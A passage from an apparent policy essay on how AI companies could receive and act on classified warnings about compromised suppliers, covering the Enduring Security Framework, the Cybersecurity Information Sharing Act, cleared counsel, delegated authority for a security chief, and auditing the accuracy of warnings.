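The Enduring Security Framework, which started at the end of 2008 as a partnership between the government and large technology and defense companies, briefed chief executives directly. Two or three times a year, the executives came to Washington and received Top Secret clearances for one day, according to GBH's *Cyber briefings scare the bejeezus out of CEOs* (2012), an NPR report.

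At a session in spring 2010, officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick." An attacker could rewrite a computer's firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware, and make the machine useless. Manufacturers knew about the design flaw but had not realized that someone could use it to destroy computers. After the briefing, they reconfigured their machines to fix the flaw before it did any damage.

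A project to secure the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, ran from September 2010 to June 2011, according to Enduring Security Framework (2024), a booklet on the partnership's history. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, described the same effort in emails to Google's leaders (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012) and named Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft as the main companies involved.

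This is the best public evidence that a one-day read-in can lead to action, though most of it comes from people who took part. The briefing probably worked better than the one for the banks because the executives learned about a flaw in their own products, which their engineers could fix without hearing everything the executives had heard.

Alexander's emails describe a sensible process in which companies' specialists agreed on what to do before the NSA briefed the chief executives on the threat "to seek their commitment". In June 2012, he invited Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, to a briefing on mobile devices, after a group of mainly Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on security principles. Schmidt declined because he would be on the other side of the country. The mobile project ended in April 2013 with requirements for making employees' own devices safe to use on company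 networks. It is unclear which companies adopted them.

An AI company could prepare for a briefing in the same order. Before any warning arrived, its engineers could work out how to replace each important data center supplier and what that would cost. If an agency then offered the chief executive a briefing, he would only have to judge whether the threat justified a plan he already understood.

A one-day clearance has drawbacks even when it works. The agency decides how to present the evidence, and the chief executive can't take the report to his own engineers or look for intelligence that contradicts it. "We scare the bejeezus out of them," a government participant told NPR. That may persuade executives to spend money, but it is a poor way to help them weigh a risk. The chief executive also can't share what he learned with his board, so he has the same problem with the directors that his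 security chief had with him.

It is unclear whether the framework still works as it did. It relied on the legal authority of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies discuss cyber risks with officials in private. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. According to the think tank FDD (2026), some industries then shared less with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped passing on the findings of its cyber working group. The council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, gives the government a larger role.

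### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The act lapsed for six weeks in fall 2025 and again for a few days around the start of February 2026 (CNAS, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

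The act directs agencies to set up procedures for sharing defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, classified indicators go to company representatives who hold suitable clearances. A cleared security chief can therefore receive secrets under the act, but the act does not permit her to tell her uncleared chief executive. The company must obey any lawful limits on how it shares or uses an indicator. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government*, receiving an indicator does not entitle the company to similar information later.

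The act also covers indicators that the government can declassify, and these are more useful to uncleared leaders. But inspectors general found in 2019 that classification still hindered sharing, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019). An indicator helps only if the compromise leaves technical traces, such as the supplier's equipment contacting a server that spies are known to use. If the government has learned only that the supplier's owner agreed to help a foreign intelligence service, the company's engineers have nothing to search for.

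Another lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would probably do little harm to government briefings, because the FBI was already giving bank staff one-day clearances two years before the act passed. The act matters more when companies share information themselves, because it shields them from lawsuits, including antitrust suits. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that exchanges between companies might collapse without it. So far, the short extensions seem to have prevented this. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off new participants. He also wanted Congress to add definitions for attacks on AI models, such as distillation.

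### Outside lawyers with clearances

A company can ask an outside lawyer to read the evidence, if the agency will grant the lawyer access. Such lawyers also depend on the government for their access, as Mark Zaid's lawsuit over his clearance showed.

The lawyer could tell the chief executive whether the security chief was acting lawfully and within the company's rules. If the agency agreed, the lawyer might also tell him whether the evidence supported her recommendation. This would be a useful check on her honesty.

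Outside counsel would be less useful for estimating the danger. The lawyer would be reading the same report as the security chief, so if the intelligence was wrong, both would probably be wrong. A second adviser who reached the same conclusion from separate evidence would help more. In the invented example, if that adviser had the same error rates as the better cell, the estimated chance of a compromise would rise from about 30% to about 77%. Outside counsel is likely to be more help when an agency demands access to customers' messages, because the company then needs to know whether the demand is legal.

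### Authority given in advance

A board can also give the security chief authority, before any warning arrives, to cut off a supplier without explaining why. The 2015 act authorizes a company to operate defensive measures on its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and does not require its chief executive to know the reason. The security chief could therefore block a supplier's connection to the network immediately and leave the contract to the lawyers.

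There seems to be no public example of an AI company giving its security chief this authority. The closest real arrangement is a Homeland Security program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. According to ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, the department gave indicators drawn from classified information to approved service providers, which used them to protect their customers' networks. A customer's chief executive could agree once, by buying the service, to let the provider act on information the executive never saw. This is easier to accept than suddenly losing a supplier, because blocking a malicious address usually causes little disruption and the provider can quickly undo it.

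The board's permission does not override the government's restrictions. An agency might share a warning on condition that the company not act on it yet, perhaps because a sudden cancellation would alert the spies. The security chief would then have to wait, even if the board had authorized her to act.

The invented example suggests a way to set a spending limit. If the cell flags 10% of sound suppliers, its advice justifies spending up to about $12 million to cut off a flagged supplier. If it flags 40%, the limit should be about $3.8 million, which is less than the cost of cutting off the supplier in the example. A board that doesn't know how often the cell flags sound suppliers should start with a low limit and raise it as evidence of the cell's accuracy grows.

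### Who gains power, and how to limit it

If the cell can act without explaining itself, power shifts from leaders who answer to stockholders to the cell and the officials who brief it. The chief executive still answers for the cost of decisions he can't examine. An agency that wanted a supplier removed from American data centers for trade policy reasons would only need to alarm one employee whose clearance the government controls, instead of convincing the company's leaders. She might not realize that the agency was using her. Even an honest cell has a reason to be too cautious, because people would blame it for a security compromise, but the $4 million comes out of somebody else's budget.

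A board can set rules for acting on classified information without learning any secrets. It could let the security chief suspend a supplier for 30 days but require the chief executive's consent to end the contract. It could put other decisions, such as dismissing a researcher or withdrawing a model, outside her authority. The security chief could keep an unclassified log of each supplier she suspended, what the suspension cost and, if the agency allowed it, how confident she was. She would record her reasons in a classified file at an approved site, for someone with a clearance to review later.

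These safeguards suit actions that are inexpensive and easy to reverse. They help much less if the supplier provides half of the company's computing power, because even a 30-day suspension could wreck a training schedule. The chief executive should make that decision personally and press the government for a tear line or a briefing.

### Who could audit a classified record

The board also needs to find out how often the cell is right. Inspectors general have staff with the necessary clearances, but their job is to examine how the government applies the 2015 act, not to grade a company's security team. The act requires reports that assess whether agencies classify indicators properly, according to the U.S. Code. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is a recent example.

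The company could instead use a cleared committee of its board or an outside firm with vetted staff, like the accountants who audited Huawei's British evaluation centre. It would have to ask the firm to assess the accuracy of the cell's warnings as well as the cell's independence. The government would have to clear the reviewers and let them see the file, so an agency whose own warnings had been poor could delay or prevent the review.

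To estimate the rate of false alarms, the reviewers would need more than a list of past warnings. They would need to know how many sound suppliers the cell had considered and left alone, and which of the flagged suppliers really were compromised. The company may never find out whether a supplier it has stopped using was compromised. Some corrections should come from the government, because the 2015 act requires procedures for telling companies that an indicator was wrong, and Directive 209 requires agencies to pass on changes in their view of a source. The cell should record all of these corrections.

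The company in the example gains by following the better cell's advice, even though that cell is wrong about roughly 70% of the suppliers it flags. A board that saw seven needless cancellations out of ten might misread the results and mistakenly take away the cell's authority. A short record is also hard to interpret, because the better cell has about a 16% chance of being right no more than once in its first ten warnings, compared with about 75% for the worse cell. A company that received two or three warnings a year might need several years to tell which kind of cell it had.

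If the agencies agreed, the reviewers could give the chief executive an unclassified figure, such as the share of warnings that later evidence supported. But the figure would cover only the warnings the cell passed on. If an agency asked the security chief to keep buying from a compromised supplier so it could watch the intruders, she would do nothing, so her log would show nothing unusual. The board could require her to record every such request, but if a request was classified, only a cleared reviewer could read the entry.
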